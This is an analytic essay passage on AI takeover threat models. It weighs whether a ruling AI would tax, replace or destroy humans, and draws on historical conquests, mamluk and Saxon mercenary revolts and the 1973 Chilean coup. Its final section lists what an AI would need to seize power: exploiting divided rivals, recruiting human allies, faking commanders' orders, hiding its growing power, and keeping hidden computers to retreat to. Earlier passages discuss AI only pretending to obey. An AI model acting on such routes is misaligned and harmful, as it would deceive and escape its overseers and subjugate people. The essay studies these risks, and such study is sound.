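The two kinds of rule are also harder to separate than the sceptics suggest. A dictator could die and leave behind police systems that keep enforcing the last instructions they received. People would still be subjugated, even though no living person ruled them and the machines had no purpose of their own. Forethought thinks coup leaders might use AI in roughly this way to pursue their goals far into the future.

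The machines might only be pretending to obey. The sultans of Egypt bought mamluks because they expected them to be loyal, and in 1250 the mamluks seized power. Forethought accepts that a coup might succeed with the help of misaligned AI systems, which would later push the new ruler aside. Rendall and colleagues similarly expect that a state might race for superintelligence to dominate the world, only for the AI to dominate instead. A dictator could test the machines' obedience by ordering them to stand down, but by then might have replaced every general and engineer who could have helped switch them off.

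## The case that a ruling AI would exploit or bargain with people, not destroy them

If AI systems pushed their owner aside and took control of the planet, and nobody could switch them off, MIRI expects that everyone would die. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that a ruling AI would usually gain more by taxing people or paying them than by taking everything they have. He accepts some of the gloomiest assumptions in the field, namely that the AI is far stronger than humanity, wants resources (because of instrumental convergence) and gives no weight to human welfare.

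The argument that a ruling AI would tax people rather than destroy them comes from a theory about human rulers. Being taxed by an AI would be better than extinction, but it would still be subjugation.

### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s, warlords held much of China. The economist Mancur Olson read that one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently much preferred him to roving bandits, who robbed a place and soon left.

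Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained the preference by the bandits' incentives. A roving bandit takes everything because he gains nothing from what he leaves behind, so his victims have little reason to produce. A stationary bandit stays, keeps other thieves out, and can collect every year. He therefore gains more by taking only part and leaving people a reason to work. He also gains by stopping them from killing each other. Olson called this stake in his subjects' output an encompassing interest. If a ruler takes a third of all income, he profits from any public work that raises the country's income by more than three times its cost.

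Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. He didn't think this made rulers kind, since a rational autocrat raises taxes until any further rise would reduce his revenue, and spends the proceeds on armies and palaces. An autocrat who expects to last only a year will seize any property worth more to him than a year's tax on it, becoming a roving bandit again. Olson suggested that subjects therefore had good reason to wish their king a long life.

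Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that much of this assumes a ruler who behaves like a profit-maximiser, and that Stalin and Mao did not. Both men held power securely for decades, yet Stalin's grain seizures helped starve more than five million people in the early 1930s, and tens of millions died in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. An AI that cared only about paperclips would be closer to Olson's calculating bandit than either man was. But if Amodei is right that AI systems pick up a jumble of humanlike motives, some systems might want to remake people as well as tax them.

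### Four ways to deal with a superintelligence

Thompson's AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy from people or steal from them. Thompson first assumes that people are in a fairly strong position, then removes their advantages.

At first, people can still punish an AI for theft, for instance by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI will trade rather than steal if it expects punishment, and it will expect punishment only if people would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft. Thompson accepts that people would put up with some theft by AI, as societies put up with some crime, because stopping all of it would be too expensive.

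Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If it steals everything, people move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory, and it earns less from then on. An AI that cares enough about its future income will therefore take only as much as it can without driving production away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

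Serfs, peasants legally tied to a lord's land, had something like this choice. After the Black Death killed a third or more of the English in 1348 and 1349, lords short of workers took in each other's runaways, and serfdom faded over the next century and a half. Russian landowners also lost serfs to their neighbours, but they got the state to stop it with a law code in 1649 that let them reclaim runaways no matter how long ago they had fled. Private owners still held about 23 million serfs when Alexander II freed them in 1861. Rival AIs might find it easier than Russian nobles did to agree on returning runaways, and Thompson accepts that such an agreement would leave people trapped.

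Thompson then supposes that people are trapped under one AI with no serious rival. He expects this AI, like Olson's stationary bandit, to tax people but leave them enough to keep producing. He thinks it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate or a legal procedure, because people who trusted those limits would produce more. Olson gives a reason to doubt that such promises would work. An autocrat has no independent judge above him, so nobody can make him keep his word. People might therefore be right not to invest, even if the AI promised sincerely.

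In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in next year's output. Thompson takes the answer from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa, where producers protected themselves by keeping little worth stealing and trading on credit, with buyers paying first. If people mine only enough zinc for themselves, the AI can steal next to nothing. It can either ignore them or pay them in advance to mine more. It will pay them if the zinc, allowing for the delay, is worth more to it than anything else it could do with its time.

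In Thompson's model, people who receive payment in advance get the best result, far better than people under the taxing monopolist, although he says that people fare worse in each case than in the one before. They do well because the AI in the model can't force anyone to work. Real conquerors used force. Overseers on sugar plantations, for example, whipped people and didn't pay them in advance. A superintelligent AI that could resist any government could presumably threaten a miner to make him work.

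Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions to hold at once:

1. People cannot impose credible sanctions.
2. They have no way to leave.
3. The AI is myopic, meaning that it cares little about the future.

He thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. Some researchers favour short-sighted AI because it would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but he warns that attempts to build it could backfire. His warning makes sense for an AI that already rules, but the researchers have the better argument before that point.

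### When people are worth keeping

These invented numbers illustrate how the taxing monopolist would choose a tax rate. If the AI charges no tax, people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year. At a tax rate of *t*, they work less and produce 100(1 − *t*) tonnes, so the AI collects 100*t*(1 − *t*). It collects the most at a rate of 50%, which yields 25 tonnes a year. Rates of 40% and 60% both yield 24 tonnes.

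The AI could instead let people produce 100 tonnes and then seize all of it. After that, nobody would produce more than they could eat or hide, and the AI would get nothing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the AI's discount factor, which is how much it values a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. With a discount factor of *d*, a tax of 25 tonnes a year forever is worth 25/(1 − *d*) today. That is more than 100 when *d* is above 0.75, so an AI that is patient enough would gain more from taxing people than from plundering them, which so far supports Thompson's argument.

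Now suppose the AI could use the same land and energy to run machines that produce 30 tonnes a year after all their costs. Thirty is more than 25, so the AI does better by clearing the people away. Its patience doesn't help them, and can even hurt them. Suppose, for example, that the machines cost 130 tonnes to build and start producing in the second year.

| Plan | Value if *d* = 0.6 | Value if *d* = 0.8 | Value if *d* = 0.95 |
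|---|---|---|---|
| Tax people at 50% for ever | 62.5 | 125 | 500 |
| Seize everything once | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seize everything, then replace people with machines | 15 | 90 | 540 |

Under these assumptions, an impatient AI plunders people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them with machines, because it has the longest time to recover the machines' cost. A digital mind's long life would therefore endanger us, although Thompson expects it to protect us.

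So Thompson's list of conditions is incomplete, because his argument holds only while human output is worth more to the ruler than the land, energy and materials people use up. Olson had applied the same test to people in his own paper. He thought that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves because a captive couldn't produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile.

The result would also change if the machines didn't need the same land. An AI with plenty of empty desert could run them there and collect 55 tonnes a year from both sources. This is partly why people argue about whether a superintelligence would ever run short of room.

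### Comparative advantage

Thompson deals with this problem mainly in a footnote about comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the principle won't save us, illustrates it with two countries that each want thirty hot dogs and thirty buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

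In Thompson's example, an AI that could mine zinc better than we can might still leave the mining to us, because its time would be better spent on interstellar engineering.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if Sylvania goes on existing. If Freedonia could take Sylvania's wheat fields and use them to supply a machine that made more hot dogs than the Sylvanians did, it would gain more by taking the fields than by trading. Yudkowsky says that European settlers treated Native Americans this way, because the land could be worth more to the settlers than the labour of the people living on it. A human engineer may be short of time, but an AI that can copy itself is short of chips and of energy, which people also use.

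Trade also doesn't guarantee people a living. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage predicts who will do which task, not what anyone will earn. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), land was scarce for most of history, and growing populations kept pay close to subsistence. Industry made labour scarce, and average returns to labour rose to about twenty times subsistence. If machines could do any work that people do, each new machine would make human work less valuable.

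*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes a defender of comparative advantage who admits that the owners of AI could bid up energy until people couldn't afford food, but who expects most governments to tax those owners or limit how much energy AI uses. That may well be right while people govern, but it doesn't help if the AI is the government.

People might remain useful for longer in a few jobs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that they will keep an advantage for a while in checking AI agents' work and telling the agents what people want, though it calls the advantage "strictly provisional". An AI with its own goals would not need anyone to tell it what people want.

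Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from us. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm us by accident, for instance through pollution, and that we might pay it to stop. But if it needs nothing from us, it is unclear what we could pay it with.

### Sheep, chickens and horses

Landlords in the west of Scotland once weighed whether their tenants were worth keeping. Around 1800 they earned a lot from kelp, a seaweed that tenants gathered and burned to make an ingredient of soap and glass. Many landlords supported an act of 1803 that made it more expensive to emigrate. In the 1820s the price of kelp collapsed and sheep looked like a better use of the land. Some landlords then paid for their tenants' passage to Canada. The tenants had somewhere to go, and the law still protected their lives, but those landlords had wanted to keep them only while kelp was profitable.

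Domestic animals show that being useful can make a species very numerous. There are about 1.5 billion cattle in the world, whereas the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any moment. Farmers have an encompassing interest in chickens as a group, but it doesn't extend to each bird. Most chickens raised for meat live about six weeks, and hatcheries in many countries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds on their first day because they will never lay eggs.

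Thompson argues that a patient AI that enslaved humanity would provide food, health care and education whenever these raised output. Slave-owners often looked at people in the same way. He calls this "a shield against gratuitous cruelty", and perhaps it would be, but a lot of cruelty has been profitable. Slave ships landed about a million Africans in Jamaica, though traders sold some of them on to other colonies. Only about 311,000 enslaved people lived there when abolition took effect in 1834. For much of that time, planters found it cheaper to buy another adult than to keep mothers and babies alive. They took more interest in births as it became clear that Britain would end the trade, which it did in 1807. This fits Thompson's logic, but it also shows that a ruler's care depends on how much it costs to replace someone, and copying a robot could cost much less than a slave did.

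Working horses are probably the best-documented case of a useful population that stopped being useful. At first, new technology increased demand for them. In *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, the historian Matthew Lowenstein describes nineteenth-century fears that railways would put horses out of work. Instead, trains carried so many more goods and passengers that towns needed more horses to move them to and from the station. Demand kept growing until engines could do almost everything a horse could.

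Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, traced what happened next on American farms.

| | Around the peak | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million (1918) | under 3 million |
| Cropland used to feed horses and mules | 93 million acres (1915) | 5 million acres |
| Tractors' share of farm pulling power | 11% (1920) | 97% |

A farm horse ate the produce of about three acres a year. Once a tractor could pull the plough, a farmer could use those acres to grow crops for sale. Many farmers were fond of their horses, but they bred fewer foals and sent many old animals to slaughter. The change was gradual, and in 1940 nearly a fifth of farms still had both a tractor and draught animals.

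Horse numbers have partly recovered. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023) counted 6.65 million horses in the United States. People keep almost all of them for riding, sport or company.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, thinks the comparison with horses fails for people. When a machine makes one thing cheaper, customers spend the savings on other things, many of which, such as elder care or live music, involve human workers. Even if AI took over 85% of the economy, and labour earned only 30% of the money spent on the rest, workers would still receive 4.5% of all spending, whereas horses had no such work to move into. This is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to end all paid work, but it relies on human customers who like dealing with other humans, and an AI that controlled the economy could spend the money on chips instead.

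### Could they keep us anyway?

Species with very different interests often get along. Ethiopian wolves wander through herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young ones alone. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues found in 2015 that wolves caught rodents on 67% of attempts among the monkeys, compared with 25% elsewhere, so scaring the herd away would make hunting harder. American beekeepers truck more than a million hives to California each February because almond growers need the bees. Optimists expect a powerful AI to find similar uses for us, or to avoid us as we avoid jellyfish. They add that we would be better partners than most animals because we can talk. If we could explain a job to ants, we might give them sugar in exchange for inspecting the inside of a wall.

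Language would make bargaining easier, but these examples all depend on a service that is hard to replace. A grower with cheap robotic pollinators would stop renting hives. Wild bees, which nobody rents, are exposed to whatever pesticides farmers spray.

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could survive a superintelligence only by staying useful to it or because it cared about us in particular. They don't think we could stay useful, because it could always rearrange our matter and energy into something that served it better. They add that people's fondness for horses did not save most of them, and would have saved fewer if someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, friendlier and more fun to ride.

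Yudkowsky argues that we can't count on a superintelligence to spare Earth just because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. He compares that hope to expecting the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, to give you $77. Arnault could easily afford it but has no reason to do it. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted all the sunlight it could get would lose a little by letting some reach Earth.

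Paul Christiano thinks superintelligences might care a little about what happens to us, and a commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* complained that Yudkowsky had not answered him. Yudkowsky calculates that all our bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If keeping us takes so little energy, a little care might be enough. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI built in a hurry probably wouldn't care about us even that much.

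If an AI kept people alive out of mild concern, they would be more like animals in a reserve than serfs. The AI would have no reason to tax them or make them work. They would still be subjugated if it governed them at all, and they could not bargain with it because it would need nothing they could withhold.

It is hard to say how much likelier extinction is than life under a ruling AI, because surveys tend to combine the two. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so we can't tell from the answers which outcome the researchers had in mind.

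Thompson's reasons for an AI to bargain would be strongest if it seized power while people still ran the mines, power stations and chip factories. But the AI would also have strong reason to use that time to replace those workers with robots. Building the robots would be the most valuable work for people to withhold, because they would have much less to withhold afterwards.

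## How outnumbered groups have taken over larger societies

Thompson's argument starts with an AI that already rules, but a real AI would first have to win power, starting with no army, territory or legal right to own anything. Small groups have sometimes taken over societies thousands of times their size, and several writers on AI use those cases as evidence of what an AI might manage. The cases suggest that an AI might not need the almost magical technology that many people assume it would need to overcome everyone else's combined strength.

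### Three conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compared three European commanders of the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, said he was not a historian and referred readers to Wikipedia for the full stories.

| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | about 500 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
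| Opponent | the Aztec empire, with several million people | the Inca empire, which was larger still | rich trading states around the Indian Ocean |
| Dates | 1519 to 1521 | 1532 to 1572 | 1506 to 1513 |
| Outcome | the Aztec capital fell and Spain took over the region | Spain ruled Peru, at first through puppet emperors | Portugal held strategic ports |

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only a modest lead in technology and strategy. The Aztecs and Incas had never seen horses, steel or gunpowder, but could still kill the men who used them. Albuquerque's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. The conquerors knew little about the places they attacked and were divided among themselves. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice its size to arrest him. Pizarro's men later fought a civil war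 over Peru.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains the Spanish conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and gone home. He attributes the rest to cunning, which the invaders had learned from practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, while their victims had never dealt with anyone like them. An AI system would have no practice at taking over the world, but Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. He thinks better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers, analysing intelligence and persuading people might be enough, and that the AI wouldn't need swarms of tiny robots.

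Kokotajlo's figures for Cortés's and Pizarro's forces are fairly accurate. Bernal Díaz, who marched with Cortés, remembered 508 soldiers, about a hundred sailors and 16 horses, while Kokotajlo lists 13 horses. Historians agree that Pizarro had 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Kokotajlo gives a volley of gunfire much of the credit for the capture of the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532, but Pizarro had only about a dozen guns, and horsemen and swordsmen did most of the killing. Atahualpa had come to the meeting with several thousand attendants, few of them armed, and had left an army of tens of thousands camped outside the town.

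Kokotajlo is wrong that Albuquerque completed his plan in 1513. That year Albuquerque failed to take Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and he secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. An attack on Calicut in 1510 went so badly that he nearly died. He was still a remarkable conqueror of ports. He captured Goa later in 1510, and in 1511 he took Malacca with little more than a thousand men. But holding a fort with a strong fleet behind it is much easier than ruling an empire.

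Kokotajlo denies that he selected a few lucky successes from many failures. He notes that the Americas had only two great empires and that the Spanish conquered both. But the historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones (reprinted in Far Outliers, *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors*, 2012). Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier gone to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men. Only four of those who marched inland with him made it back to Mexico.

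The cases support the claim that outnumbered groups occasionally take over larger societies, but a typical adventurer with a few hundred men probably starved or was killed by arrows. Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, at least one success can be likely when there are many attempts. Fifty independent attempts with a 2% chance each would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same society are not independent, though, because each failure warns people about the next attempt.

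### Did disease do the work?

Readers of the post objected mainly that Kokotajlo had understated the role of smallpox. Matthew Barnett, one of the critics whom Kokotajlo credits, argued that epidemics were the main reason the conquests succeeded. Europeans had grown up with smallpox, measles and influenza, and Native Americans had no immunity to them. In Peru, an epidemic had apparently killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, setting off a civil war that Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Barnett thought that a society that has lost nine people in ten has no chain of command left and hardly counts as a civilisation. In his view, we can learn little about strategy from the conquests, and people who worry about AI should worry that it might engineer a pandemic.

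Kokotajlo gave two main reasons why disease alone can't explain these conquests. First, if the Spaniards faced odds of ten thousand to one and disease killed 90% of their opponents, the odds were still a thousand to one, so something else has to explain why they won. Second, disease didn't help Albuquerque, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with much the same infections as Europeans. Kokotajlo still added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew the caveat after reading what he called three giant history books.

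The order of events in Mexico mostly supports his view. By the time smallpox reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in the autumn of 1520, Cortés had made an alliance with the city-state of Tlaxcala, entered the capital as the emperor Montezuma's guest, and fled from it with heavy losses. Smallpox then killed Montezuma's successor within months of his taking the throne and weakened the city before the final siege. It killed Cortés's allies as well. Few historians think that close to 90% of the population died in that first epidemic. Central Mexico may eventually have lost that large a share of its people, but over about a century and several epidemics.

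Peru fits Barnett's account better, since the civil war that followed Huayna Capac's death gave Pizarro his opportunity, although some researchers doubt that smallpox killed Huayna Capac. Kokotajlo suggested the Black Death as a test, and it did not let small groups of foreigners take over Europe's kingdoms. The test is not quite fair, because the plague was also killing the potential invaders in the 1340s.

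Disease probably helped the Spaniards keep power more than it helped them take it. Kokotajlo wondered about this in a reply to another reader. Subjugation has to last, and a sick and shrinking population had little chance of expelling the Spaniards while ships kept bringing more of them.

Barnett could also have disputed the odds by pointing out that the two sides at Tenochtitlan in 1521 were roughly equal in size. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies attacked the city, and 80,000 to 300,000 warriors defended it.

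### The people who did most of the fighting

Historians now pay much more attention to these allies. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Jason Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and says that scholars spent centuries on the misleading question of how a few Spaniards beat the armies of huge empires. The new books examine how people of many origins came together, each for their own reasons.

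Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades before Cortés arrived. It fought him first and then joined him. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Spanish invasion would have been impossible without such allies. The Tlaxcalans supplied food, local knowledge, a safe place to retreat to and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. Other peoples also helped the Spaniards, and continued to for decades. In 1560 the rulers of Huejotzingo reminded the king of Spain that they had marched with his soldiers as far as Guatemala, according to an account by Restall reprinted in Far Outliers' *New World Allies of the Conquistadors* (2012). When the Spaniards came to the Maya town of Calkini in 1541, warriors from central Mexico arrived first and gathered up the tribute.

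Restall attributes the Spanish victories to disease, native disunity and steel. If any one of these had been missing, he thinks, Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed. He gives little weight to Spanish guns, which were scarce, slow and useless when the powder got damp, but more to steel swords, because a man with one could fight for hours and take only light wounds. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*) found Restall less convincing when he questioned the superiority of Spanish weapons. *Burying the White Gods* (2003) treats technology as central, and counts ships, navigation, horses and printing along with weapons. It also finds little evidence that the Mexicans ever seriously took the Spaniards for gods. They noticed the gap in technology at once and responded to it shrewdly.

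These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. According to Restall, steel rarely won a campaign by itself, but it kept the Spaniards alive until their allies could rescue them. A modest technical advantage was enough for that.

It is less clear whether Cortés was using his local allies or they were using him. Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra's *When Montezuma Met Cortés* summarises a later book by Restall, which argues that Cortés controlled very little. In Restall's account, the Tlaxcalans chose his route and planned a massacre at Cholula, a city that had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. Restall also argues that Montezuma was never Cortés's prisoner, that he let about 250 battered Spaniards into the capital much as he added rare animals to his zoo, and that the final siege was largely a war between native noble families. If Restall is right, Kokotajlo's picture of brilliant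 invaders manipulating naive locals is badly wrong, at least for Mexico.

The Spaniards still ended up in charge. Carballo attributes this to the allies misjudging what they were agreeing to. A victorious Mesoamerican city usually collected tribute and left the losers' politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had reason to expect something similar. Spain, however, wanted to govern directly. Tlaxcala kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, partly by constantly reminding the Crown how loyal it had been.

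Kokotajlo's talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, gave allies a much larger role. He described military takeover as convincing people to obey you, with each victory bringing in allies for the next battle. A commenter on the published transcript compared this to an epidemic, which spreads or dies out depending on whether each case causes more than one other. Suppose an army of 500 doubles with each victory because new allies far outnumber its losses. After eight victories it has 128,000 fighters. If it instead loses slightly more people than it gains and shrinks by 5% with each victory, it has about 330 left after eight. When an army gains more people than it loses with each victory, its final size depends mostly on how many people there are to recruit.

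Of the rival explanations, alliances apply best to AI. An epidemic might well help an AI, which can't catch smallpox, but one that killed nearly everyone would leave hardly anyone to rule or to run the power stations. Alliances don't depend on anything specific to the sixteenth century. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people who have AI advisers and people who don't. The people with advisers win, but by then the advisers have become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

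### Mercenaries who stayed

Harari prefers the example of Vortigern, a fifth-century king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. As Harari told it in the Davos talk that Digital Watch transcribed, the mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. The story is part myth and part history, as he acknowledged. He said leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but don't consider that an AI they bring in to fight a war could do the same.

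The earliest surviving account of Saxon mercenaries turning on the Britons who invited them comes from Gildas, a British cleric who probably wrote in the first half of the sixth century. He says that a "proud tyrant" and his council invited the Saxons to fight off raiders from the north. Three ships came, and then more. The Saxons complained that their monthly supplies were too small, broke the agreement and plundered the country. Gildas uses Roman terms for provisioning foreign troops under treaty, so he may have known something about a real arrangement. But he was writing a sermon on his countrymen's sins, and he gives no date for the invitation. He also says that the Britons fought back and won a long peace, so even in his account the mercenaries did not take the whole country quickly.

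Bede, a Northumbrian monk, finished his history in 731, nearly three centuries after the supposed invitation. He named Vortigern and the Saxon leaders Hengist and Horsa, and dated the Saxons' arrival to about 449. In his account, the newcomers sent word home that the island was fertile and the Britons cowardly, which is close to what Harari told his audience.

Ancient DNA shows that far more people came than a few shiploads of soldiers, though it can't show whether anyone invited the Saxons. In *The Anglo-Saxon migration and the formation of the early English gene pool*, Joscha Gretzinger and colleagues (2022) analysed DNA from 460 medieval people, 278 of them from England. Those from eastern England had up to 76% of their ancestry from what are now northern Germany, Denmark and nearby areas. Both women and men came, and they mixed with the people already there. Among men buried with weapons,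 local ancestry was about as common as immigrant ancestry.

A garrison's rebellion may have started this, but it took generations of immigration to change the country so much. Harari also told leaders at Davos to think of AI systems as immigrants who would arrive by the millions, at the speed of light and without needing visas. The DNA evidence supports that comparison better than the comparison with mercenaries.

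### Egypt's slave soldiers

The records are much better for the mamluks, who seized Egypt in 1250. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub did not trust his relatives or his other troops, so he bought boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, raised them as Muslims and cavalrymen, and freed them when they finished training. His favourite regiment lived on an island in the Nile and had perhaps a thousand men, in a country of several million.

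In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. Al-Salih died that November, and his widow, Shajar al-Durr, hid his death with the help of senior commanders so the army would not lose heart. In February 1250 the regiment broke the French attack at Mansura. Al-Salih's son Turanshah then arrived to claim the throne, gave the best posts to his own followers and threatened his father's mamluks. They killed him on 2 May. Shajar al-Durr, a former slave herself, reigned for about eighty days before the mamluk commander Aybak became sultan. For a while he kept a child from the old dynasty as co-ruler for appearances. Mamluks kept up their numbers by buying more boys and ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

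Al-Salih's training made his mamluks loyal to him and to one another, but not to his heir. An AI system might fail similarly if training taught it to obey its makers in familiar circumstances but not to accept whoever replaced them. The mamluks also struck when a new master seemed about to get rid of them, which is when instrumental convergence would predict trouble from a machine. But the mamluks wanted rank, money and their lives for ordinary human reasons that did not come from training.

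The janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' elite infantry, were also slave soldiers and had similar opportunities. They deposed several sultans and killed Osman II in 1622, but they always put another member of the same family on the throne.

### Chile in 1973

On 11 September 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's elected socialist president. Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the coup as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover. Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections that March, up from 36% in 1970, but he could do little to stop the military from turning on him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. To Chin, the coup shows how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful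 group with different aims, in a way that is hard to prevent or reverse. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks an autonomous AI might one day organise one remotely.

Allende had more warning than this suggests. Loyal troops had put down an attempted coup in June. In August he gave command of the army to General Augusto Pinochet, partly because the outgoing commander vouched for him, and Pinochet joined the plot within three weeks. The plotters also had a lot of help. A majority in the lower house had accused Allende of breaking the constitution, and the United States had spent millions of dollars on his opponents. Above all, the officers already commanded the soldiers, ships and aircraft. An AI system that tried to organise a coup from outside would begin without any of these advantages.

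Political scientists usually define a coup as an attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the head of government. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI systems can contribute to a coup under this definition, but can't make an event a coup just by coordinating it, because people inside the state have to act. The paper argues that a quieter change is more plausible, in which officials keep signing the decisions while machines determine which options they have. That looks more like gradual disempowerment than like the 1973 coup in Chile.

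### What an AI system would need

These takeovers share several mechanisms. Each mechanism would require something different of an AI system, and the systems of December 2026 lack something important for each.

**Divided opponents.** Tlaxcala hated the Aztecs, Atahualpa had just fought a war against his brother, and Chile's politicians were bitterly divided. The East India Company exploited a similar split at Plassey. An AI system would need a quarrel in which one side expected to gain by giving it more power, and rival companies and governments have many such quarrels. Cortés, as an outsider, was free to choose a side and could negotiate with anyone who would talk to him, but an AI system usually runs on computers that belong to one party, which can switch it off if it is caught dealing with another.

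AI systems might be divided too. Kokotajlo expects them to coordinate well enough to win even while competing, as the Spaniards did. But the Spaniards shared a king, a language and a religion. Copies of one model might have as much in common, whereas there is no obvious reason systems from rival companies would.

**Local allies.** An AI system without robots would need people to act for it in the physical world. It could pay, persuade or deceive them, or offer them victory over somebody they hated. But it has no money of its own and no government behind it. Cortés gained an audience partly by claiming to speak for a powerful king, even while that king's officials were trying to arrest him. An AI system would find it harder to show that it could protect its allies or keep a promise, but it might not need to if people saw it as a useful product and never thought of themselves as its allies.

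The mamluks and Pinochet could move so fast because they controlled the armed forces from the start. An AI system would need either direct control of weapons or soldiers who believed that its orders came from their lawful commanders. No AI system commands an army, and people still load, fuel and repair almost every weapon.

Issuing false orders would be easier than assembling a robot army. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* draws on Naunihal Singh's research on coups, which found that officers watch for signs of who is winning because they don't want to be on the losing side. This is why plotters often seize the broadcasting station. An AI system that could imitate a general's voice and block real messages could produce convincing signs of victory, but it would have to keep up the deception while thousands of officers tried to check it. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon seized the national radio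 and announced a takeover, but loyal troops ended the attempt within hours.

A large lead in weapons design could remove the need for human soldiers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes one scenario in which a few misaligned systems quickly invent far more powerful technology, and another in which millions of copies slowly erode human control. It notes that many alignment researchers worry mainly about the slow scenario, which is less like what the conquistadors did.

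**Surprise.** Atahualpa did not expect 168 men to attack him inside his own empire, and the men who killed Turanshah had just helped him win a war. An AI system would need people to keep misreading it until they could no longer stop it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this might be easier for a machine than for human plotters, because its growing power could look natural and even beneficial. An AI could make thousands of small changes to how an organisation gets information and makes decisions, without holding a secret meeting that someone might discover.

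But an AI system has less privacy than any human conspirator. Its makers can test it thousands of times, record what it writes and examine its workings, though their methods remain imperfect. People have also been discussing machine takeovers since Samuel Butler's letter of 1863, whereas nobody had told Atahualpa about Cortés. Japan shows how much a warning can help. Dutch traders told Japan's government that an American fleet was coming before Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853. Japan had to accept unfavourable treaties, but no foreigner got close enough to kidnap its ruler, and it was other Japanese who overthrew the old government in 1868.

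**Somewhere to retreat.** Cortés lost hundreds of men when he fled Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, and the Aztecs might have finished off the rest if Tlaxcala had not taken them in. Albuquerque lost Goa once before he captured it for good, and he could wait offshore in between. To survive a failed attempt, an AI system would need computers that its opponents could not find or shut down. Copying itself might be quick, but the most capable models need a lot of specialised chips and electricity, and nearly all of that equipment is in data centres with owners, staff and bills. The system would probably need people with their own reasons for sheltering it, as Cortés had in Tlaxcala.

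## What tests and incidents show about the power and conduct of AI systems

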